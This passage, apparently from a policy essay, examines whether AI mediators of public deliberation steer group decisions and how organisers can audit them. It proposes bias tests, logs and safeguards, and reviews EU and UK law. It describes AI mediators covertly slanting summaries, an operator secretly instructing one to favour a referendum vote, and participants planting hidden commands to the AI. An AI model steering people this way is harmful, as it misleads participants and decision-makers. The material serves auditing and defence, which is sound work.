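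Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), accepts that AI can be good for deliberation but questions the nature of machine-generated agreement. In Zaghouani's summary of the argument, optimising for consensus may conflict with participants' communicative autonomy, roughly their freedom to work out a position with one another. Zaghouani also cites Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), who object that such tools take the politics out of public decisions by treating them as technical problems. Henrik Skaug Sætra, in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), asks whether participants come to understand and respect their opponents or the AI merely finds words that everyone can accept.

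One of Palomo Hernández's criticisms fits the Habermas Machine's predecessor better than the Habermas Machine itself. He describes a utilitarian system that adds up each person's predicted agreement and picks the highest total, but the Habermas Machine uses predicted rankings. His underlying objection still applies to both systems, because they start from people's existing preferences, while deliberation is supposed to let people reconsider them.

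Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground is a looser idea than consensus. They take the term from linguistics, where it means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement of common ground could therefore record where the group agrees and where it disagrees, and serve as the agenda for the next meeting. Participants might also accept an outcome they dislike because the process was fair. One advantage of private mediation over open debate is that people may be franker when nobody is there to judge them.

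This is a good account of what a mediator could do, but a less convincing defence of the one the team tested. That mediator's training rewarded popular statements. An honest description of a disagreement may be popular, but nothing in the design ensures it. Tessler and colleagues warn that optimising for endorsement in very large groups might produce short, bland statements.

Part of this dispute can be measured. Researchers could list the disagreements in a group's original opinions and count how many appear in the final statement. Zaghouani proposes that every draft include a line naming the value conflicts that remain. Comparing drafts with and without this line would show how much the line reduces endorsement.

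Seeking agreement isn't manipulation if participants know that this is the aim, but it can still mislead the people who act on the result. Suppose all five neighbours endorse "We want a safer street" although they still disagree about closing it. The statement is true, but if the council reads it as support for closure, the organiser who reported a consensus is partly responsible for the misreading.

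### The reply that human facilitators steer too

Defenders of AI mediators can point out that human facilitators also choose which remarks to repeat and which questions to ask. Groups without a facilitator are not a neutral baseline either, because confident members may dominate them. A difference between mediated and unmediated groups could therefore mean that the mediator corrected a distortion.

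This is a strong reason not to treat every shift as a fault, but a false statement about what the group thinks is still wrong, whoever makes it. It also doesn't show whether the AI steers more or less than the person it would replace. Existing comparisons mostly measure other things, such as how impartial a statement seems. Tessler and colleagues cite a study in which automated facilitation on Stanford's platform matched human moderators on several quality ratings, but those ratings don't show which way decisions moved.

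A study could help test this argument by randomly assigning groups to the AI, trained human facilitators or no facilitator, and recording the shift on each option. It would need to include many human facilitators, because their biases can partly cancel out. In an invented example, a city holds discussions on 500 streets, and 50 human facilitators run ten each. Their biases for or against closure average zero, with a standard deviation of 6 points. An AI mediator has a bias of 2 points towards closure on every street.

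The AI is fairer to most individual streets, because the human facilitator on a typical street has a larger bias. The human facilitators are probably fairer to the city as a whole, because their biases average out to within about 1 point of zero (the standard deviation is 6/√50, or 0.85), while the AI's remains at 2. If the human facilitators have similar backgrounds and share a lean of 3 points, the AI is fairer to both.

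A trial therefore has to estimate both the average human lean and how much it varies between facilitators. If the standard deviation is 6 points, a trial with nine facilitators can estimate the average to within about 4 points, and it takes about 36 to get within 2, even if each facilitator runs enough groups for their own lean to be known precisely. Parisi and colleagues justify their lack of human facilitators partly by arguing that using the same AI throughout removes variation between facilitators. That is sensible for comparing prompts, but a trial that tests for manipulation needs to measure that variation.

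Sætra suggests a simpler experiment to test whether people judge identical statements differently when they come from an AI rather than a human mediator. He worries that people may examine a text less critically if they believe its source is neutral. If so, an AI that people see as neutral could move them further than a human mediator with the same lean.

### A worked case: one member's unusual proposal

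Suppose the mediator on our street repeats an outlying proposal, as Parisi and colleagues report their facilitators often did. Four of the five neighbours are debating closure and speed humps when the fifth writes, "What about making it one-way?" The mediator lists a one-way system as the third of three options in its summary and mentions it again in its next two summaries. The group adopts it unanimously.

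We can't judge a single group by comparing the mediator with a trusted process. Across many groups where somebody raises the idea, the council might find that 40% adopt it with the mediator and 15% with balanced briefings and experts. That difference would justify a closer look, but the mediator may have helped groups see the merit of a good idea that the others overlooked.

The organiser can check whether the neighbours accept the influence by telling them that only one person had suggested a one-way system before the first summary, and that the mediator then mentioned it three times. The neighbours then vote again in private. If all five still want it, there is little to object to, although some may be sticking to their earlier vote out of habit. If support falls to two, the other three had probably relied on an impression that the idea was popular, which they now reject.

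The transcript gives some indication of whether reasons persuaded the neighbours, because it shows whether they went on to discuss ambulances and buses or simply agreed once the option was on the list. The organiser can also delete one contribution and generate the summary again, which Zaghouani calls knockout regeneration. If the one-way system still appears without the fifth neighbour's message, the mediator can supply the idea itself.

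To test for equal treatment, the organiser needs other transcripts in which a single person makes an unusual proposal. Suppose the mediator repeats 70 out of 100 such proposals when they would restrict traffic, but only 45 out of 100 when they would make driving easier. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, and it shows a lean even if every summary is accurate. If the two rates are about equal, the mediator amplifies lone proposals whichever side they favour, which an organiser could defend as a way of getting quiet members heard.

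The verdict also depends on the summary's wording. "One of you suggested a one-way system" is accurate, and repeating it is acceptable if the mediator does the same for lone proposals of every kind. "Three options have emerged" is also true, but readers may take it to mean that the options have similar support, which is a fault worth correcting. The case for calling it manipulation becomes strong if the vote changes once the neighbours learn how many people support each option. "The group is leaning towards a one-way system" would be false at the time of the first summary. If the neighbours adopted the proposal because they believed that sentence, the mediator manipulated them, even if the proposal was good.

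Deciding whether the shift in the charity study was manipulation would require the same kind of evidence. That evidence includes how the facilitators described support for low offers to the Global Fund for Women, and whether the groups would have kept their allocations after learning how many members had made those offers.

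## Choosing safeguards and checking that they work

Once organisers have decided what kind of influence is unacceptable, they need to prevent it or at least detect it in time. Steering can come from the model's own leanings, the operator's instructions or participants who manipulate the system, and no single safeguard prevents all three. The table lists the main safeguards in the order an organiser would apply them. "Proposed" means that people have recommended the safeguard but reported no test of it.

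| Safeguard | Source of steering it targets | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the prompt, model version and selection rule | Operator | Made one outside audit possible |
| Remove instructions one at a time | Operator | Tested on Grok, not on a mediator |
| Have an independent tester run the audit | Operator, model | Proposed as a routine, though outside researchers have located a bias this way |
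| Let speakers correct restatements | Model | Partly tested, and people correct little |
| Let the group criticise its statement | Model | Tested, and critiques improve approval |
| Compare drafts from several models | Model | Weak, because models often lean the same way |
| Let the group silence the mediator | Model, operator | One study of 18 pairs |
| Keep a human facilitator in charge | All three | Proposed |
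| Keep complete logs | All three | Used in research, for detection only |
| Run unmediated groups and report by direction | Model, operator | Tested, for detection only |

### Before the event: publishing the instructions

Outsiders can't test a mediator they can't reproduce, so its operator should first publish the full prompt, the exact model version, the settings that control randomness, the number of drafts, and the rule for choosing among them, including how it breaks ties. Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace a bias in X's "Explain this post" feature to one guideline because X had published how the feature works. Li and colleagues set a good example by printing the neutrality rules of their reflection chatbot. One rule forbids the chatbot to imply that a position is "more enlightened or reasonable", which is specific enough for a reader to check against a transcript.

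The selection rule matters because a system can favour one side after drafting is finished. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* reports that two of the Habermas Machine's creators, Michiel Bakker and Michael Henry Tessler, acknowledged a risk of bias towards majority opinions. Someone who had read only the prompt could not check for this.

Publishing the instructions discourages an operator from slanting them and helps others find an accidental slant. It does not reveal the model's own leanings, and it fails if the system used on the day differs from the published one. Suppliers update their models, and some mediators' instructions change too. A language model wrote and revised the rulebook for GUIDE, the second facilitator Liu and colleagues tested, and that rulebook lacked a few fixed constraints from the researchers' own prompts, such as the ten-minute limit on discussion. The organiser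 should therefore freeze the version before testing, and the tester should repeat part of the audit on the morning of the event. The mediator's wording will vary between tests, but its average bias should be about the same.

### Finding the faulty instruction, and choosing who tests

Removing instructions one at a time, as in the Grok audit, is easy with a short prompt. GUIDE's rulebook has 53 rules, so testing each one takes 54 runs, including one with the full rulebook. A tester can save time by dividing the rules into seven blocks of seven or eight and first removing one block at a time. That takes eight runs, and finding the faulty rule within a block takes at most eight more. This shortcut assumes that one rule causes most of the bias. If no removal makes a difference, the bias probably comes from the model itself or from several overlapping rules.

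Whoever runs these tests should not work for the operator. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) favour a similar separation between the authority that commissions a public process and the organisation that runs it, partly to prevent fraud. Someone testing a mediator also needs the right to publish the results and a fee that does not depend on them. Weinberg found that public bodies often give up their audit rights, so the organiser should settle these terms before signing a contract.

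Ovadya and colleagues also provide a form, the Democratic System Card, for recording such an assessment. It describes how a process works, uses guiding questions to assess its quality, and ends with a judgement of how much power the process can be trusted with. That judgement uses their Democracy Levels, which run from 0, where an authority decides alone, to 5. At Level 1 the public's conclusions only inform the authority, and at Level 3 they bind it.

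Their sample card for the Habermas Machine candidly describes the system's robustness as "not fully tested" and its safeguards against attack as limited. It also notes that someone who posts a very extreme opinion might influence the model more than others do, and that outsiders can't easily audit how the system weighs opinions. But the sample is partial and stops before the judgement about power. The assessment also isn't independent, because Bakker co-wrote both the paper with the card and the original study of the machine.

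The card has no guiding question about which way a system tends to move decisions. An organiser who uses the card should add one and answer it with the measured bias. The online template lets a language model write the first draft of the card, which is convenient but makes measured answers more important.

The tester should also simulate dishonest participants. Zaghouani proposes adding near-copies of a contribution to see whether they change which contributions the statement appears to draw on. The suggested limit is a change in fewer than 10% of the top three sources. Another proposed check is to look for contributions that contain hidden commands to the AI. To test for exaggeration, the tester can generate a statement from five sincere opinions, rewrite one opinion in extreme terms, then generate a new statement and see how far it moves from the first. Zaghouani's paper describes a design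 but reports no results, so the 10% limit is only a starting point.

### During the event: letting speakers correct the mediator

The mediator should show each restatement beside the speaker's original words and let the speaker edit or reject it before anyone else reads it. The speaker can then restore a condition that the mediator dropped or soften a verb that it strengthened.

Some tools let a whole room check the AI's analysis. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a Dutch product. Participants scan a QR code and record small-group conversations on their own phones. The software transcribes the conversations and identifies themes while everyone is still present, so participants can challenge and refine its interpretation. The company claims almost 3,000 projects in two years. That is some evidence that checking in the room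 is practical, but not of how many errors people catch.

Tessler and colleagues suggested in 2026 that participants should also see how the system predicts they would rank the drafts, and correct any errors. When the system's prediction of someone's preferences is uncertain, it could ask a clarifying question. This could help people whose writing the model misinterprets. Even when a restatement is accurate, the prediction based on it can be wrong, and the speaker would otherwise never see that prediction.

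Röttger and colleagues' editing experiment suggests that people may not use these opportunities much. To find out how much to rely on speakers, an organiser can hold a rehearsal with volunteers and deliberately alter some of the restatements. Suppose the volunteers correct 18 of 20 restatements that reverse their position, but only 4 of 20 that leave out a condition they set. The organiser can then trust speakers to catch most reversals, but needs the audit for missing conditions.

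### Why everyone can approve a slanted account

Even perfectly attentive speakers cannot catch every kind of steering, because each of them approves only one part of what the group hears.

Suppose each neighbour approves any restatement within 0.05 of their own position on the scale from 0 (against closing the street) to 1 (in favour). A neighbour at 0.60 would approve anything from 0.55 to 0.65. Several accurate restatements fall within each neighbour's range, and if the mediator always chooses the one most favourable to closure, everybody approves and the group sounds 0.05 more favourable than it is. Approval limits the bias to what people will tolerate, but does not remove it. A speaker would have to know that everyone else's words had also shifted towards closure to notice the problem.

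Selective repetition is even harder for speakers to catch. The mediator might restate all five neighbours' views accurately, then mention closure four more times and speed humps only once. The neighbour who suggested humps has already approved the restatement of her view and has nothing in it to correct. The imbalance appears only across the whole discussion, which nobody was asked to approve. Showing a running count on a screen of how often the mediator has mentioned each proposal would at least let participants see the imbalance and object to it.

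Automatic checks can have the same blind spot. Zaghouani's coverage score sorts contributions into clusters of similar views and looks for each cluster in the group statement:

*coverage = sum over all clusters of (cluster's weight × similarity of its best-matching clause)*

Only the best match counts, so a statement that mentions a view once can score as high as one that mentions it four times. The similarity measure can also give a high score to a clause that reverses someone's position, as it did in Cunningham and colleagues' example about doughnuts. The score is better suited to finding views that are missing altogether.

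### Letting the group criticise its statement

A critique round lets people object to the group statement as a whole, and it has better experimental support than most of the other safeguards. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments preferred the revised statements to the initial ones, but they might have done so only because they had put effort into criticising the initial ones. To test this, Tessler and colleagues had 245 people in 50 groups write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which was given the critiques. People preferred the statements that used the critiques, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

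Critiques therefore improve the text in the judgement of the people who wrote them, but it is less clear that they reduce steering. Participants' own opinions still drifted towards the majority. A small lean in the statement may also go uncriticised because nobody notices it. Participants could not see one another's opinions, so they could tell when their own point was missing but not when someone else's was. Showing the original opinions anonymously beside the statement would help, but it would take more of the participants' time.

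Zaghouani describes a more formal procedure in which each person can normally challenge up to three clauses per round. In a hypothetical example, 200 people discuss transport, and 12 of them want better access for disabled passengers. The draft mentions only "inclusive design", so one of the 12 challenges it for leaving out wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The system offers three new wordings, and the participant chooses one.

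The procedure also lets participants veto a text, which forces the group to reconsider it. But the suggested threshold is 20% of active participants, or 40 people in this example, so the 12 could not veto a text on their own. A minority that small would depend on individual challenges and on the facilitators, who can veto a text if they record their reasons.

### Comparing drafts from several models

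Asking models from different developers to summarise the same discussion can expose an error that only one of them makes. Agreement between them is much weaker evidence that the summaries are accurate, because the models may share a bias. They learn from much of the same public text, and their developers may reward similar answers in later training. This is a plausible reason the models in Tsirtsis and colleagues' audit mostly leaned the same way, though the audit did not test the cause.

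Suppose three models have directional biases of +0.06, +0.03 and +0.06. Their drafts look similar because the biases differ by at most 0.03, but averaging the three models still leaves a bias of 0.05. An organiser who only compares the models with one another will miss this shared bias. Detecting it requires comparing the drafts with the participants' original words as well.

The same problem affects AI critics. Tessler and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which AI-written criticism helped people find more flaws in summaries. Such criticism could also help someone check a long transcript, but a critic that shares the mediator's lean may overlook the flaws caused by that lean.

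### Keeping people in control

The group should be able to silence the mediator. In Johnson and colleagues' study of 18 pairs, control over the voice agent gave people protected time to talk without it. But the politeness that led people to include it may also stop them from muting it. It is safer to schedule periods without the mediator, or to keep it silent unless someone calls on it. Neither measure affects what it tells people privately or what it writes after the discussion.

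*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), a position paper, proposes a stricter limit. Under this proposal, AI can prompt people to reflect, group similar opinions and help with moderation, but it need not draw conclusions on their behalf. Without AI-written conclusions, there are no drafts to slant or select. But the proposed moderation includes recommending comments, so the AI would still influence what people read.

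If the AI does write drafts, a human facilitator can edit them before the group sees them, as Tessler and colleagues suggest. A facilitator may have noticed sarcasm or reluctance that a transcript does not show, and can recognise when one participant is trying to flood the discussion. The main danger is that the draft anchors the facilitator's judgment too. Facilitators would reduce this risk by writing down the group's main positions before opening the draft. To check the safeguard, a tester can remove one position from some practice drafts and count how often facilitators restore it.

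A human editor will not necessarily make the statement fairer. In the original Habermas Machine study, 155 outside raters compared the machine's statements with those written by amateur human mediators. Their ratings showed no statistically significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. A trained facilitator might do better, but would still have leanings.

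Human review also becomes harder as groups grow. Zaghouani estimates that a review would take half an hour for 500 participants and more than 24 hours for 50,000. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing the work. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the mediator would combine the tables' statements ten at a time until one remained. People could then inspect the statements at every stage, and they would need to because a lean can enter at each one. A shift of 0.03 at each of the three stages could add up to as much as 0.09.

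### After the event: logs and results by direction

Logs allow someone to find steering later, but they do not prevent it. They should include everyone's original words, all restatements and corrections, every draft and predicted ranking, the facilitator's edits, and the prompt and model version.

GUIDE's logs are a useful model because the facilitator records at every turn whether it spoke or stayed silent, why, what it said, and which of its rules it applied. Recording silences is especially valuable because a mediator can also steer by failing to help someone. Liu and colleagues warn that facilitators like theirs could be misused to steer groups, and present the readable rulebook and cited rules as a way to audit for this.

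The rule a mediator cites for a decision may not be the real reason for it, because the same model produces both the decision and the citation. A tester can check by deleting the rule and replaying that moment in the discussion several times. If the mediator usually makes the same decision without the rule, the rule does little to explain that decision.

A mediator can also apply a fair rule unevenly. Suppose it has a rule to invite quiet members to speak, and it invites 80% of the quiet people who support closure but 40% of those who oppose it. Every citation of the rule may be correct, but the discussion will still be lopsided. Some participants in Liu and colleagues' first study, before GUIDE had its learned rulebook, complained that the facilitator followed up with only one or two people. An auditor should count how often the mediator applies each rule to each side.

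Some of GUIDE's learned rules might reduce steering directly, because they favour questions over numerical templates that could anchor a group's decision. Such anchoring is one suspected cause of the shift in the charity study. A language model judging the quality of facilitation preferred actions based on these rules to those of the earlier facilitators in 61% to 65% of cases, but this does not show that the rules reduced steering.

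Detailed logs reduce participants' privacy. Zaghouani warns that tracing phrases to individuals may make people less candid about sensitive subjects, and recommends using different levels of consent and deleting unnecessary data after the deliberation. The organiser should tell participants who can read the logs, and keep the logs until the tester has finished.

Comparison with unmediated groups is the only safeguard in the table that measures whether the mediator changed decisions. The organiser should report the size, direction and margin of error of the shift on every option, even when the result is unremarkable, so that other organisers can pool the data with their own.

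### A checklist for a 60-person assembly

In this invented example, a town brings together 60 residents at 12 tables of five to advise the council on closing streets near schools. Each table has a human facilitator. At six tables chosen at random, an AI mediator also restates contributions, summarises the discussion and drafts a statement. The council will treat the result as advice, which is Level 1 in Ovadya and colleagues' framework. The checks below are in addition to any legal requirements.

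| When | What to check | Who signs off | Result that stops the mediator's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks before | The vendor has published and frozen the prompt, model version and selection rule | Council officer | The vendor refuses, or changes anything after testing |
| Four weeks before | Directional bias in restatements of 400 texts, half from each side | Independent tester | The 95% interval extends beyond −0.05 or +0.05, or more than 2% of either side's restatements change sides |
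| Four weeks before | How often the mediator repeats a lone proposal, using 400 proposals from each side inserted into old transcripts | Independent tester | The rates for the two sides differ by more than 8 percentage points |
| Two weeks before | Whether volunteers correct 20 deliberately reversed restatements | Lead facilitator | They miss more than two |
| During the assembly | Corrections by speakers, and critiques of each table's statement | Table facilitator | Two reversed restatements at one table stop it there, and problems at two tables stop it everywhere |
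| Before publication | A second private vote, after residents learn how many people held each position at the start | Lead facilitator and two residents chosen by lot | The majority changes sides, in which case the organiser also withdraws the statement |
| Afterwards | The shift on each option at the six mediated tables, compared with the other six | Independent tester | A shift too large to be chance suspends future use until someone explains it |

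The vendor does not sign off any of these checks. The limits are matters of judgement, and the council should agree on them before it sees any results.

The limit of 0.05 is based on the earlier invented four-arm trial, where a bias of that size moved support by 2.5 points. A council that expects a close vote should choose a lower limit. With 400 texts, the margin of error is about 0.015 by the earlier estimate, so the measured average must lie between −0.035 and +0.035 to pass.

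The whole interval has to fit within the limits because the vendor should have to show that the mediator's bias is small. If the rule blocked only mediators with a statistically significant bias, a vendor could get almost any system approved by testing it on ten texts.

Similar reasoning applies to repetition. With 400 proposals from each side, chance alone can produce a difference of about 7 points in either direction, so a mediator that passes with a measured difference of 8 points or less probably has a true difference of less than 15. That is still lenient, and testing more proposals would allow a stricter limit. These tests take little work because the tester only has to count mentions.

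The final comparison is the weakest of these checks. With six tables in each condition and a standard deviation of 15 points, it can reliably detect only shifts of about 24 points or more. It might reveal a gross failure, but finding no clear shift would not show that the mediator isn't steering opinion. An assembly of this size has to rely mostly on the tests run before it opens.

The organiser also needs a plan for continuing without the mediator, with someone ready to take notes at each table. Otherwise, the organiser will be under strong pressure to ignore a failed check once 60 people are seated.

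## What the law requires of suppliers and organisers

The council sets the limits in that checklist for itself. If the town is in the European Union, the main law binding the council and its supplier is the AI Act, which is in force according to EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of legislation. Its duties apply in stages, and in July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of them.

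The Act distinguishes between a "provider", who develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a "deployer", who uses it. In a typical consultation, the vendor is the provider and the council is the deployer. The company that makes the underlying language model has separate duties.

### The ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) has applied since 2 February 2025. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments from the European Parliament led to a wider ban that includes other manipulative and deceptive techniques, harm to groups, and effects that nobody intended. A regulator has to show four things:

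1. Someone put the system on the market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques had the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision and so leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The result was significant harm to them or to someone else, or such harm was reasonably likely.

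The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets each condition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The Commission's idea of a subliminal technique includes images that flash by too quickly to see, but also other influences on people's opinions that they are unaware of. One of its examples is drawing attention to some content so that people miss the rest. A mediator that mentions one proposal four times and another once might fit this description. Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information, such as a summary that reports a nonexistent majority. An accurate summary could also be deceptive, because the Commission draws on consumer law, under which true information can be misleading if its presentation distorts the consumer's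 decision.

The manipulation does not have to be intentional. A system might learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rate them highly, which is relevant to any mediator trained on participants' approval. However, the Commission excludes manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is likely. It is also lenient about a language model's accidental false statements, but much less so if the system is used in a sensitive context such as an election.

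The distortion has to be substantial. Regulators generally consider the effect on an average member of the group, and do not have to prove that a given percentage of people changed their minds. In the invented four-arm trial, the ordinary mediator's biased wording moved support for closure by one point out of 100. A court would be very unlikely to find that this appreciably impaired anyone's judgement.

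Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. The main types the European Commission lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and losing a fair say in a decision is not among them. Broader harm to society can add to these, but the effects on individuals must still be significant. A shopkeeper who loses most of her customers when the street closes has suffered financial harm, and it does not matter that she took no part in the discussion. The regulator would still need a plausible causal link from the mediator's techniques through the group's decision to her losses, and would ask whether the council or vendor could have foreseen those losses.

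Providers and deployers who break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined, so a council might escape a penalty that its vendor would have to pay. Any participant who suspects a breach can complain to the national regulator.

The ban should not prevent a mirrored trial like the one proposed earlier. Its volunteers are unlikely to suffer significant harm, and the Commission treats informed consent as one sign that influence is not manipulative.

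### Telling people that an AI is involved

Under Article 50, providers must make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. A deployer who publishes such text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must disclose that an AI wrote it.

Tsirtsis and colleagues think that social media platforms will rarely count as publishers of this kind. A council that publishes a group statement about its streets fits the description much better. But the disclosure duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A council whose facilitators edit every statement as a safeguard may therefore not have to tell readers that an AI wrote the draft, though it probably should.

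The marking duty also has an exception for systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the meaning of their input. A vendor might claim this exception for restatements. An audit of directional bias would be a good test of that claim.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Cobalt confirms in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Only the marking duty has a later date, and only for providers whose systems were already on the market. The text of the Omnibus on EUR-Lex gives them until 2 December 2026.

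None of this requires anyone to disclose which way a mediator leans. The Commission expects labels to reduce the risk of harmful effects on people's opinions, but even explicit warnings about bias did little to reduce its effect in the experiments described earlier.

### The companies that make the models

Articles 53 and 55 have applied to makers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Article 53 requires these companies to document how they trained and tested a model, and to tell businesses that build on it about its capabilities and limitations. Tsirtsis and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether these duties include testing for a tendency to push texts in one direction. A vendor can ask the model's maker for such test results, but the maker may not have any.

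Article 55 adds duties for the most powerful models, which the Act identifies mainly by whether training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their makers must evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that biased rewriting counts as a systemic risk, because the Act's examples, such as discriminatory content and disinformation, are more serious.

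That may be too pessimistic about deliberate steering. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) requires companies that follow it to assess systemic risks including "harmful manipulation", which concerns the strategic distortion of beliefs in large populations or among important decision-makers. This could cover a model that is unusually good at covert persuasion, but not an accidental lean in a summary, because that isn't strategic.

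### Elections and referendums

Annex III of the Act lists "high-risk" uses of AI, which are legal but subject to strict requirements. Point 8(b) covers systems *intended* to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible.

Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that this category could become relevant if research showed that AI features influence how people vote. But whether a system falls into the category depends on its purpose, so proof of an accidental effect would not be enough.

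The focus on purpose also makes secret steering hard to classify. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, and a secret instruction to favour one side is unlikely to appear there. A regulator could argue that the operator who gave the instruction has given the system a new, high-risk purpose. The operator would then take over the provider's duties under Article 25, and the original supplier would have to help with documents and access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. But the regulator would first have to find the instruction, which makes secret steering much harder to classify than a campaign that openly advertises a persuasive chatbot.

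The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*; National Law Review). Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although the original Act set this exemption to end in August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities.

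### Mediators on large platforms

If a mediator is built into a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, the Digital Services Act also applies. The platform must assess and reduce its systemic risks, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Since the Omnibus, these risk assessments and audits are the starting point for checking such a mediator under the AI Act. A council's own consultation website is far too small to be covered.

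Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that biased rewriting would qualify as a systemic risk here either, because it need not involve false information. But by their own account, the law lists negative effects on civic discourse and elections separately from illegal content, and a true but one-sided summary could have such effects. Their stronger objection is that nobody has yet shown that biased rewriting causes these effects on a real platform.

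They also doubt that the EU will enforce the law against large American companies, though it has done so at least once. In 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for not giving researchers access to public data. An outside audit of a mediator would need the same kind of access.

### Two cases

In the first case, a council uses an AI mediator in a discussion about closing a street, and the mediator's restatements lean slightly towards closure, though nobody planned this. In the second, a town is about to hold a referendum on the closure, and the company running the online discussion secretly instructs the mediator to favour a yes vote.

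| Rule | Applies from | Accidental lean | Secret instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Almost certainly not broken | Broken only if significant harm is likely |
| Duties of model makers | 2 August 2025 | Fall on the model's maker | Fall on the model's maker |
| Telling people about the AI | 2 August 2026 | Applies, but does not reveal the lean | Applies, but does not reveal the instruction |
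| High-risk requirements | 2 December 2027 | Do not apply | Probably apply, if someone finds the instruction |
| Digital Services Act | Already applies | Very large platforms only | Very large platforms only |

The council can keep using the AI as long as it makes sure that the AI is disclosed where the law requires this. Its legal position would be weaker if it had ignored an audit that revealed the AI's lean, because the exception for incidental manipulation depends on taking precautions. Even then, it would not break the ban without significant harm.

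The company's behaviour meets most of the conditions for the ban. It chose a manipulative technique and meant to change how people vote, so a regulator would not have to prove intent from the results alone. The case could still fail because closing a street may not cause significant harm.

The harm condition can also make the legality of steering depend on which side it favours. Suppose the referendum is about abolishing a disability benefit. Steering voters towards abolition would probably cause recipients serious financial harm, while using the same method to steer them towards keeping the benefit would cause no comparable harm. The ban might therefore apply only to an operator who favoured abolition, even though an operator who favoured the benefit would have treated voters with the same disrespect. Both would fail the earlier test of whether a mediator treats opposing positions alike.

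The EU's rules on political advertising may also apply to the company. They require labels on paid messages designed to influence a referendum, and a slanted summary might count as one. The company may also have broken national election law.

### Is subtle steering mostly legal?

Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that biases like the ones they found are "still legal". In the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of the study, senior author Sandra Wachter calls AI mediation a way of influencing opinion that "the law has yet to catch up with".

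The study's legal analysis leaves out Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the most obvious candidate for a rule against steering. It also describes the Act as not yet in force, although this ban had applied for more than a year when the study appeared in 2026. The Commission's guidelines weaken the study's argument in some respects, because they cover unintended manipulation, effects on opinion and misleading uses of accurate information.

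Even so, the conclusion mostly holds for accidental steering. The ban requires a substantial effect on the individual, whereas Tsirtsis and colleagues worry about steering that has a small effect on each person and a large one only across a population. A lawyer could argue for a broader reading, because the European Commission considers the number of people affected when it assesses harm, and the recital that explains the ban, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, mentions harms that accumulate. But many slight distortions do not obviously amount to one material distortion, and the Commission wants the prohibitions interpreted narrowly because the fines are high.

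Deliberate steering may be illegal. Whether it breaks the ban depends on how much harm it is likely to cause, and no court has settled how much harm a manipulated vote does.

### Testing for bias under data protection law

The AI Act does not require a council to test an ordinary mediator for bias, and testing can raise legal problems. An audit that labels residents' old consultation responses by position may record their political opinions, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive.

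Article 4a, which the Omnibus added to the Act, permits the use of such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. For an ordinary mediator, the bias must be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. The data may be used only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate. It must also not be passed to "other parties", which could make it hard to employ an independent tester. The simplest solution is to use anonymised responses, or to pay volunteers to write new ones and obtain their explicit consent.

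### Guidance for public bodies and a British comparison

Official guidance gives organisers some useful principles but sets no limit on steering. The OECD's good practice principles for deliberative processes (2020) recommend that a team at arm's length from the commissioning authority run the process. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) requires states that ratify it to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. In the UK, central government departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions, while councils can do so voluntarily. None of these texts recommends or requires that organisers measure which way a mediator moves opinion.

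Ordinary British public law may be more useful. Courts apply the Gunning principles, named after a 1985 case about school closures in Brent. A public body must consult while its plans are still open to change, give people enough information and time to respond, and conscientiously take their responses into account.

In 2014 the UK Supreme Court applied these principles to Haringey, a London borough that had consulted residents about reducing help with council tax. The consultation document implied there was no other way to cover a funding shortfall, although the council had considered and rejected several alternatives. The court ruled the consultation unlawful.

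A mediator that repeatedly left one option out of its summaries could create a similar problem. A council that relied on a distorted summary might also struggle to show that it had properly considered what residents wrote. The residents would need to prove only that the consultation was unfair, not that anyone intended the distortion or that it caused significant harm. The most useful evidence would be the original responses and the mediator's summaries of them.
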